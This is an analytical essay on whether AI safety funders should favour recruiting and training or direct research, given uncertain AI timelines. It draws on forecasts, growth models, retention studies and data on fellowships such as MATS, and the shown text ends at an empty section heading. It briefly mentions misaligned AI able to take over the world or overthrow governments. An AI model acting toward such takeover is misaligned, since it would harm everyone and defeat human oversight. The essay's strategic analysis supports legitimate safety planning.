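# How to divide AI safety movement-building between short and long timelines

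## Movement-building for AI safety and the uncertain date of transformative AI

Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, often have to choose between recruiting students and paying researchers who can start next month. A university outreach programme draws students into the field through reading groups, courses and summer fellowships, but the students need years before they can lead a research project or draft a law. Paying researchers may produce results within the year, but the field is no larger when their grant ends.

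Which grant does more good depends on when AI transforms the world, which nobody knows. If it happens in three years, most of the students will arrive too late to help. If it takes twenty-five, a programme that trains a few good researchers a year, some of whom recruit others, could do far more good than a single round of salaries.

Movement-building, or field-building, is work that increases the people, money, skill and influence available for AI safety later. It includes student outreach, mentoring schemes, starting new organisations, fundraising and slowly gaining influence with governments. Direct work is research, policy or advocacy that itself reduces the risk. Some activities do both. For example, a doctoral student publishes research while training, and a book can change a policy and persuade a reader to join the field.

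The practical difference is how long an effort takes to affect the risk. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in spring 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts founding a research field, building a movement, completing a doctorate and training students in AI safety among the kinds of work that are very useful, but only after some years. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field.

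The funder's choice is one case of an older dispute among longtermists, who hold that the effect of present actions on the far future matters enormously. Patient longtermists would invest their resources until a later time when they can do more good, while urgent longtermists think the decisive period is now and would spend accordingly. Transformative AI makes the dispute more pressing because savings and half-trained recruits may be worth little once it arrives.

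### Timelines as distributions

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. Ord's working threshold is a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims departed from what people want) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord set the bar this high because plans that mature after that point are likely to be severely disrupted, so people want them to produce results before then.

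"Timelines" are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Short timelines put most of the probability before about 2030, medium timelines in the 2030s, and long timelines in the 2040s or later. The meanings of these labels have changed over time. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which many defenders of long timelines now give as their estimate.

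Nearly all careful forecasts of transformative AI peak a few years out and have a long right tail, because it cannot arrive earlier than tomorrow but obstacles could delay it for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for short timelines, gave a forecast of this shape in spring 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Forethought published, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the central 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

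Someone deciding on an outreach programme needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive after the programme has produced results, which can't be worked out from the median alone. Ord split Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. On those figures, a programme that produces results by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and one that produces results by January 2033 has a 37% chance. Another forecaster with the same 2030 median could give quite different probabilities for both dates.

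In a 2026 post for the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin shows the same problem in a career decision. Someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes each later year of work 40% more effective. If they treat a median date of late 2033 as a deadline, they are choosing between seven years of ordinary work and five years at 1.4 times the effect, which are equal. The options tie only because the calculation uses a single date. When Levin spreads the probability over several periods, the answer changes, and it changes again when some periods count for more than others.

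### Forecasts before and after autumn 2026

Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In the first half of the year, Levin's *Multiplier* post reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of a narrower threshold, the full automation of AI research and development, at 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

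Larger panels predicted later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and members of the public. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must surpass top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs.

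The 2028 and 2050 dates differ partly because they refer to different thresholds. A company can automate its programming long before AI can do nearly everyone's desk work. The forecasts also assume different conditions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, chose to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who expects governments or companies to slow development should therefore expect later dates than theirs.

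All of these forecasts predate the autumn's advances in mathematics and in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The advances in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in 88 hours. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI doing this was about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

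Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

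Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power. If faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to labour is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

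The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier between August and November, which it had not expected to do. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

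Others moved in the same direction for partly different reasons. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel was heavily influenced by what had happened in mathematics, because AI research, in Patel's view, consists largely of the same kind of well-scoped, checkable problem. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in a 16 November interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slowed down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026),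 agreed with the direction of these updates but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline.

Among those who have spoken since the autumn results, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has the forecast furthest from Kokotajlo's. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), from 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040; an earlier median, for the full automation of remote work, was 2045. The two disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI, with a fixed stock of computing power and data, for long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil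 thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident that it can.

How far a planner should follow the November updates depends partly on the METR assessment, which the AI Futures Project names as its biggest single reason for updating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The estimate of a doubling also depends on the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times with different analyses of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. An acceleration of 1.1 times would hardly justify changing a forecast.

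The forecasters' record, however, counts against the late dates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters and the public underestimating it most. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a good reason to discount the panel's 2050, but a weaker reason to discount Ord's 2038, because Ord's threshold requires the world to change, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The probability has shifted towards the next few years, but much later dates remain possible. For a programme whose first students graduate around 2029, the chance of being overtaken ranges from Erdil's 20% to over 50%.

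### Probability times leverage

That chance does not settle the choice of grant, because effort may achieve more in some scenarios than in others. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be the real one, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. It depends partly on neglectedness, meaning how little work others will have done on the problem by the time someone must solve it, and partly on how clearly people can see what will help. The weight a scenario deserves in planning is its probability multiplied by the leverage of effort within it:

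*weight of scenario i = pᵢ × Lᵢ ÷ Σⱼ (pⱼ × Lⱼ)*

Here *p* is probability and *L* is leverage, and dividing by the sum over all scenarios makes the weights add up to 100%.

In a worked example in the *Multiplier* post, Levin uses the share of important decisions about AI that will fall in each period instead of the probability that AI arrives in it. Greenblatt endorsed these shares in conversation. Levin then assumes that effort counts three times as much before 2029, and a third as much after 2036, as it does from 2029 through 2036.

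| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Accounting for leverage gives the period before 2029 the largest weight instead of the smallest, which turns the master's degree from a good idea into a bad one. Without leverage, a person who starts work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by 2036, and a graduate, who misses the first period, scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. (Levin assumes that the degree makes no difference after 2036.) With leverage, the score is 90 to 63 against the degree. Levin concedes that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But they could be far off without changing the result, because the degree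 scores worse as long as work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

Movement-builders hedge when they put more effort into short timelines than the probability of those timelines alone warrants, because being unprepared would be so harmful. They wager on a less likely timeline when they act as if it were the real one because effort would achieve more there. The formula can support either approach. It shows where the next unit of effort does the most good, but returns usually fall as more money and people go to one scenario, so the weights don't directly give each scenario's share of the budget.

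The same arithmetic applies to the two grants. Suppose that outreach achieves nothing if AI overtakes every human expert before 2029, and *k* times as much as the researchers would if it does not. Let *p* be the probability of the early arrival, and let *L* be the researchers' leverage in that case relative to the later one. Outreach is then the better grant when

*k > 1 + L × p ÷ (1 − p)*

With equal leverage and Erdil's 20%, outreach has to do more than 1.25 times as much good as the researchers in worlds where it takes effect in time. At 50%, just under Kokotajlo's figure, it has to do more than twice as much. If early effort counts three times as much, these thresholds rise to 1.75 and 4. An outreach programme might meet all of them or none, depending on its quality, so a funder needs an estimate of *k* as much as a view about dates.

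## Recruiting and training now versus working on the problem now

The size of *k* depends on what a year of labour produces when someone spends it on recruiting and training instead of research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work benefit from starting early and which benefit from waiting. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord's main worked example was AI. Of the five effects Ord named, one is a reason to leave research until later, and four are reasons to start some kinds of work early.

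### Why timing changes the value of work

Ord uses "nearsightedness" to mean that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone might spend a decade working on making self-improving AI safer. By the end, it may be clear that AI was not the largest risk, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Nobody could blame the researcher for failing to foresee this, but the same work would have achieved more later, when people knew more.

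Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and correcting its direction. The earlier this happens, the more years of work go in the right direction. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists for one risk when it should have been building more general-purpose labour.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Someone who gets a degree at 22 has more years to use it than someone who gets one at 40. Ord thought lowering the risk of collapse was a particularly important form of self-improvement for organisations and movements.

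Growth is labour that produces more labour. A person who earns money and invests it at a few percent above inflation can buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. Recruiting can increase labour faster, by 10% a year or more, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours later.

Serial depth is the number of stages that must happen in order. Builders cannot start the tenth floor before the ninth, even if there are more of them. If averting a risk takes a long chain of discoveries, researchers who all arrive in the final year cannot make up the lost time. Ord was least certain of this effect, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

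Movement-builders avoid much of the nearsightedness problem when they create general-purpose resources, which others can later use for whatever turns out to matter. Ord listed money, earning potential, political influence and advocates for the cause. A donor who saves money now can later fund a research area that nobody has thought of yet, but a researcher who spends five years on the wrong technique can't convert that work into work on the right one. Trained people fall in between. A student who has learned to judge evidence and run a project stays useful if the field changes direction, while one who has mastered a single method for inspecting neural networks runs much the same risk of having chosen the wrong method as the researchers who developed it.

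Ord also guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, because of nearsightedness. Labour spent on growth, or on improving the movement's direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Ord didn't base either estimate on data or a model, and suggested that quantitative models might improve on the qualitative picture.

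### Thirty years and five years

Ord was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Ord expected the best career advice to change as the date approached, from movement-building and course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Ord's current median for transformative AI is 2038, close to the survey's 2040, though the thresholds differ. So about half the wait is over even for someone whose expected date has hardly moved. Someone who expects AI in five years is already at the last stage of Ord's sequence, specialist technical work.

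The argument from growth is much weaker over five years than over thirty. If one hour becomes a hundred over thirty years by steady compounding, the growth rate is about 17% a year, and at that rate one hour becomes only 2.2 hours in five years. If one hour becomes ten over thirty years, it becomes only 1.5 in five. To expand tenfold within five years, a movement would have to grow by 58% a year.

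Short timelines also weaken the case for long training. Someone with *H* years left who spends *s* of them training has to become *H ÷ (H − s)* times as effective to break even. A two-year degree therefore has to raise their effectiveness by 7% with thirty years left and by 67% with five, which is well above the 40% in Levin's example. A three-month course has to raise it by only 5% with five years left.

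The case for course setting weakens less with a five-year timeline, since a funder can move money from a weak project to a strong one within months and benefit for most of the five years. Serial depth becomes a reason to begin research at once, because a programme of four consecutive year-long stages fits into five years only if it starts in the first year.

Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait if timelines are short. In the Forethought essay, Ord expects that AI arriving in 2028 would probably involve the same major players and main technologies as today, whereas by 2035 the core technology may well have changed. A researcher who expects AI within a few years can therefore experiment on systems that probably resemble the ones that matter. In that case, a tenfold penalty for working now is hard to defend, which further favours direct work.

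How much value recruiting and training retain under a deadline depends on the payoff lag, the time between an effort and its effect on the risk. Ord's recent example is a book that takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and reach enough readers. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book retains about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. A project with the same lag would retain between 37% and 72% of its value under Kokotajlo's forecast from the same spring.

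Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Ord's reason is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. But Ord also says that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

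### An invented example: a year of mentoring

A book has its effect more or less at once, whereas a new researcher keeps working for years. This invented example shows how much difference that makes. An experienced researcher can spend the coming year on research or on mentoring. The year of research produces one researcher-year of direct work, while the year of mentoring produces one extra researcher, who becomes productive three years from now and works until AI arrives. "Extra" means after subtracting trainees who drop out or would have joined the field anyway.

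| AI arrives in | Probability | Researcher-years from mentoring | Researcher-years from direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 years | 0.4 | 12 | 1 |
| Expected | | 5.4 | 1 |

The expected yield from mentoring is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4 researcher-years. Another route to the same number works for any forecast. Where *T* is the arrival time in years,

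*expected researcher-years = P(T ≥ 4) + P(T ≥ 5) + P(T ≥ 6) + …*

Each term is the chance that the recruit completes that year of work before AI arrives. Here the chance is 0.7 for each of the fourth and fifth years and 0.4 for each of the next ten, which again gives 1.4 + 4 = 5.4 expected years of work.

Nearly nine-tenths of the yield from mentoring comes from the 15-year case. Someone certain that AI will arrive in five years can expect two researcher-years from mentoring and one from research. Someone who thinks two years and five years are equally likely, and rules out anything later, can expect one from each. A one-in-twelve chance that AI takes 15 years is enough for mentoring to match research on average, even if mentoring yields nothing otherwise.

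The result depends just as heavily on the assumption of one extra researcher per year of mentoring. If half of the trainees would have joined the field anyway and a fifth of the others drop out, the mentor has to train two and a half people to add one. Mentoring still breaks even if adding one researcher takes about five and a half years of a mentor's time, but finding out how close real programmes come to that limit would require measurement. Funders should also count the new researcher's salary over an expected 5.4 years, which makes mentoring look worse per dollar than per year of the mentor's time.

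This calculation counts every researcher-year equally, no matter when it occurs. But returns usually diminish as a field grows, because early researchers take the best problems. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, the recruit's contribution is worth 0.92 present researcher-years if AI arrives in five years and 2.4 if it arrives in 15, and the expected yield drops from 5.4 to 1.2. At a loss of about 23% a year, mentoring and research are equally valuable.

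Early years may also matter more for other reasons. If direct work counts three times as much when AI arrives in two years, as Levin assumed for the years before 2029, its expected value rises from 1 to 1.6. Mentoring still wins easily if that is the only change, but if returns also fall by 20% a year, mentoring is worth only 1.2 and loses. Making both changes probably overstates the case for direct work, since early work has extra leverage partly because few people have worked on the problem yet, and the falling returns already reflect that. Still, modest adjustments are enough to turn mentoring's lead of more than five to one into a close call.

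### How long growth can compound

The example also leaves out a possible benefit of recruiting, since its recruit never recruits anyone else. The hope that a movement will compound depends on recruits becoming recruiters.

Wage gave the boldest version of that hope in *The haste consideration*, and thought most people could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to take up altruistic work in less than two years. Someone who spends two years recruiting such a person and then stops altruistic work does at least as much good as someone who does nothing for two years and then has a full altruistic career, because the recruit has that career instead. So two years of recruiting now can be worth as much as everything the recruiter would do afterwards.

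In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik converts this into an annual rate of return *r*, where *(1 + r)ᴺ = 2* and *N* is the number of years it takes to create another person like yourself. If *N* is 2, the return is 41% a year, and one person would become more than 32,000 within thirty years. Tomasik doubts that such rates can last, and asks whether activists in 1975 whose movement was growing by 50% a year should have valued a year of their own work almost 200,000 times as much as a year of work in 2005.

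Growth usually follows an S-curve. Tomasik illustrates this with wealth, then applies the same idea to building a movement. Wealth in successive periods is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then 50 in each of the next fifteen, for a total of 884. A head start of one period removes the initial 1 and adds another 50 at the end, which brings the total to 933. This is an increase of only 5.5%, although someone who saw only the first few periods would think the return was almost 100% per period.

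A deadline changes this, because if AI arrives after the fifth period, the total is 28 without the head start and 51 with it, a gain of 82%. Tomasik accepts that haste may be roughly right if AI arrives while the curve is still steep. The plateau is therefore mainly an objection for people who expect long timelines. With short timelines, the problem is the time between generations of recruits. If each recruit needs three years before becoming productive and training a successor, only one generation gets any work done within five years, compared with four within 15.

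Growth can also reverse. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, courses and student groups for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others and has supplied AI safety with many recruits. Li (2026) reports in *CEA is growing again* that, after two years of moderate decline, the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, at every level from casual readers to people in high-impact jobs. The figures mostly count clicks, course graduates and conference attendance, so they are evidence of how steadily interest grows but not much evidence of how many people become researchers.

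Some recruits eventually lose interest or change their priorities, which members of the movement call value drift. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) collects six estimates of how many people left both effective altruism and the careers it recommends. Of 69 people who attended a retreat in 2014, about ten had left six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Survey responses suggested that 40% of a wider group, many of them less involved, left within four years. Todd's overall five-year estimates, which also count people who only reduced their involvement, range from 10% for the most committed and socially integrated members to 40% for people who had pledged to give to charity but otherwise took little part.

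Losses of this size are not unusual. *Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% for the 2,000 most engaged people with 54% for highly involved participants in Southern Baptist megachurch youth ministries, and 15–51% for activists who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Recent recruits probably resemble the loosely attached groups more than the retreat's speakers, and Todd found that departures were concentrated in the early years. Todd's estimates also assume that the movement survives, and they predate the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of its largest donors. For a mentor, even a 40% loss is a smaller problem than the payoff lag. If every departure came at the start, a 40% loss would cut the expected 5.4 researcher-years to a little over three, whereas AI arriving in two years would cut them to zero.

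Fast growth may lower the quality of the work. Ord warned that it could add noise, change the movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. Wentworth (2024) claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* that something like this had already happened. According to Wentworth, student clubs had become the main way into alignment research, and most of their members lacked the technical background to make progress on its hardest problems. Newcomers who try hard problems soon see that they are making no progress and leave, while those who pick easy problems produce results, attract funding and stay, so the field gradually fills with people working on easy problems. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

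Wentworth assumed the field was in a poor state and did not try to measure it. One reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared replied that it was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a research mentoring programme, and that choosing tractable problems is often correct. Another found the criticism of the recruiting pipeline insightful. If Wentworth is even partly right, the three-year lag in the mentoring example is too short for undergraduates, who would need many more years of study. Recruiting people who already have the skills would avoid most of that delay, so mid-career outreach suits short timelines better than student outreach.

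Skills also go out of date. Mentors now teach methods suited to current language models, but Ord points out that neither these models nor transformers, the design behind them, existed nine years before the Forethought essay. A recruit who starts work in 2029 and stays for twelve years will probably have to relearn much of the subject. AI may take over the work before then. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to outdo the best human teams in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that happens, a trainee who becomes productive in 2029 might have little research left to do, even if the wider world has not yet changed. Alternatively, people who can direct and check large numbers of AI researchers might be more valuable than any researcher today. Mentors who expect automation soon therefore have a reason to teach research judgement as well as techniques.

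### Why recruiters need researchers

A young movement still can't put off all research until it has grown. Ord allowed for some early research to help the movement grow and set its course. Researchers may need to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Their results can also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream scientists, who would add far more labour than the movement could recruit by itself. Ord also thought that if the work stays abstract for too long, it becomes extremely difficult to raise funds or hold a movement together.

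A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 argued more bluntly that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about doing research attract people who like to talk. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Ord says recruiters are much more convincing if a large part of their organisation's time, perhaps half, goes into its actual work.

The right proportion probably changes as a movement ages. The Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) sets out a model in which people differ in their awareness of a movement and their attitude towards it. Publicity increases awareness, advocacy improves attitudes, and direct work can improve attitudes too, by showing that members are committed and that there is something useful to do. In the model, the effect on growth is a key consideration for an early-stage movement, while direct work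 is usually better for a relatively mature one.

It is unclear which description fits AI safety now. In January 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum reshared Ord's essay and asked whether effective altruists should have put more into community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and because people and money had several times been drawn away from projects that were producing growth. Only a handful of people commented, and none could say how much the research given up for growth would have been worth.

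A mentoring programme also has a practical need for research, because its mentors must be active researchers. Time spent on trainees takes them away from the research that attracts the next applicants, and a programme that expands faster than its supply of good mentors will add less than one extra researcher for each year of a mentor's time.

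## How fast field-building programmes pay off, and how they have responded to shorter forecasts

The mentoring example assumed that a year of a mentor's time adds one researcher, who becomes productive after three years. Several training programmes publish figures relevant to both assumptions, but most come from the programmes' own staff, and none compares participants with similar people who did not take part.

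### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. Its author searched the web for organisations and estimated the staff of each from its website. The same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers for 2022.

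On those estimates, technical staff grew by 26% a year, while an exponential curve fitted to the newer data gives 21%. Both rates are rough. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* dataset gives each organisation the same headcount in every year since its founding, so it overstates the field's earlier size and misses growth inside organisations. The 2022 estimate used an older list, so part of the jump since then may come from better searching.

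The total is uncertain too. A reader who works on technical safety at a university replied that many academics do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation, and the author agreed that the count leaves them out. The count also overcounts in places. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics, and Apart Research appears twice in the technical list.

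Other counts define the field differently. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) looked at staffing in the AI companies and thought the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that offers free online courses in AI safety, put the number of people working full time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* says that 100,000 people need to be working on AI safety by 2030. To get there from 2,500 in four years, the field would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year. At 26% a year, it would reach about 6,300.

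### From a first course to a job

BlueDot Impact has also published one of the few figures on how long it takes newcomers to find work. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows 342 people who were offered places on an introductory course. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they applied. About two years later, BlueDot checked their public profiles and surveyed them, and concluded that 123 were working on it more or less full time. That is a net gain of 105, equal to about a third of those who started outside the field.

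The course can't be credited with all 105. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot says only that the course got them there sooner and made them more effective. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. ChatGPT also came out during those two years and drew attention and money to AI safety independently of the course. BlueDot's analysis does not follow the 108 applicants it turned down, who would be the obvious comparison group.

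The course cost about £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. If all 20 recruits count as extra people, each cost £7,500. If only five do, each cost £30,000, which is still less than employing a researcher for a year. These figures leave out the participants' own time and any later training they needed, but the cost would have to be several times higher for the course to look expensive. The least certain parts of this estimate are how many of the recruits are extra and how good their work is.

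Later courses have probably placed a smaller share of their students in AI safety jobs. BlueDot had trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. If 36% of them worked full time on AI safety, as in the 2022 group, that would be more than 3,600 people, which exceeds Erwan's estimate for the entire field. Many recent students have not had two years to find a job, and a course that takes thousands of people a year probably attracts more who are only curious.

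A programme that mostly brings people into the field sooner, rather than adding new people, loses little of its value under short timelines but gains little from long ones. Suppose the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months early. That adds about 43 years of work in total, nearly all of it soon. The 20 extra people add 20 years of work for every year they stay. The speed-up is worth about twice as much as the new recruits if AI overtakes them after one year, but only about a fifth as much if they have ten years.

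### Research fellowships

Fellowships take people who are closer to being able to do research. MATS, the best documented fellowship, pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks. It took on 446 fellows in the four years to early 2026, and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a similar figure from an earlier survey of the first four cohorts. Of the 72 alumni who responded, 78% were working on alignment or control, as employees, interns or independent researchers. Respondents made up 46% of alumni from those cohorts, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

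Public profiles reduce this problem, because people do not have to answer a survey to appear in the data. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% were still in AI safety. Clay called this result "more directional than a conclusion". The dataset includes current fellows, and Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% had gone to leading AI companies in jobs outside the safety teams, where they may be speeding up AI development.

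Two independent figures of about 80% suggest that most fellows stay in the field, at least for the first few years, but they do not show how many joined because of a fellowship. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, and people who can win one of those places might well have entered the field anyway. Adding up the programmes' totals would also overstate their effect, because the same person may appear in several. About a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship, and some had gone from technical courses such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) to MATS.

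In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how much earlier they had published because of the programme. Ten per cent said more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. These figures rest on alumni's guesses about when they would have published otherwise, but they suggest that some of the benefit arrives quickly.

A later survey shows roughly how long the research takes. MATS (2026) analysed answers that alumni gave in the third quarter of 2025, when the eighth programme was finishing or had just finished. Combining the cohorts in its results gives these shares:

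| Latest programme attended | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth to sixth | 43 | 79% | 47% |
| Seventh | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Eighth | 33 | 36% | 18% |

Most respondents had published something within a year of starting, but papers at leading conferences took longer. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply, so it treats the survey results as an upper bound. The employment figures from the same survey are less reliable. The results by cohort put 83–100% of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50–80% or more. In one cohort, 94% were supposedly at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company.

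Fellows can also become employers, which in theory makes early recruiting more valuable. By MATS's count, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation. The 2025 field count lists 29 staff across three of those organisations, Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. The first MATS cohort started in the winter of 2021–22, and Apollo and Timaeus both date from 2023. So some recruits were recruiting others within about two years, compared with three years in the mentoring example, although they might have founded something similar without MATS.

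### Which activities pay off soonest

How soon a recruit can do useful work depends mostly on how much they still have to learn. This gives a rough ordering of programmes, although only the rows for fellowships and introductory courses are supported by alumni data.

| Activity | Time to full-time work | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring experienced professionals | Weeks to months | They already have most of the skills |
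| Helping lab staff or entrepreneurs start organisations | Months to two years | Founders need money and staff first |
| Research fellowships, such as MATS | Months to about a year | About one fellow in ten does a second fellowship |
| Technical courses, such as ARENA | Months to two years | Some students go on to a fellowship |
| Introductory courses, such as BlueDot's | Up to two years for about a third | The careers of the 2022 group |
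| University groups | One to five years | Most members have a degree to finish |
| School outreach | Five to ten years or more | Pupils must finish school and usually a degree |

Some university groups place people sooner than the table suggests. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of one student group went into AI safety roles in a single academic year. They call the year an outlier, and advise other groups to identify promising members early and invest heavily in them. A group that recruits doctoral students and final-year undergraduates can have about the same lag as a fellowship, but most first-year undergraduates recruited today will graduate in 2030.

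The activities with the shortest lag are not necessarily the best, because experienced people are scarce and many already do useful work. But ranking activities by lag shows which ones lose value as forecasts shorten. If the median date moves from 2040 to 2033, school outreach loses much of its value and fellowships lose little. If it moves to 2028, introductory courses lose much of their value too.

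### How the training and advice organisations changed course

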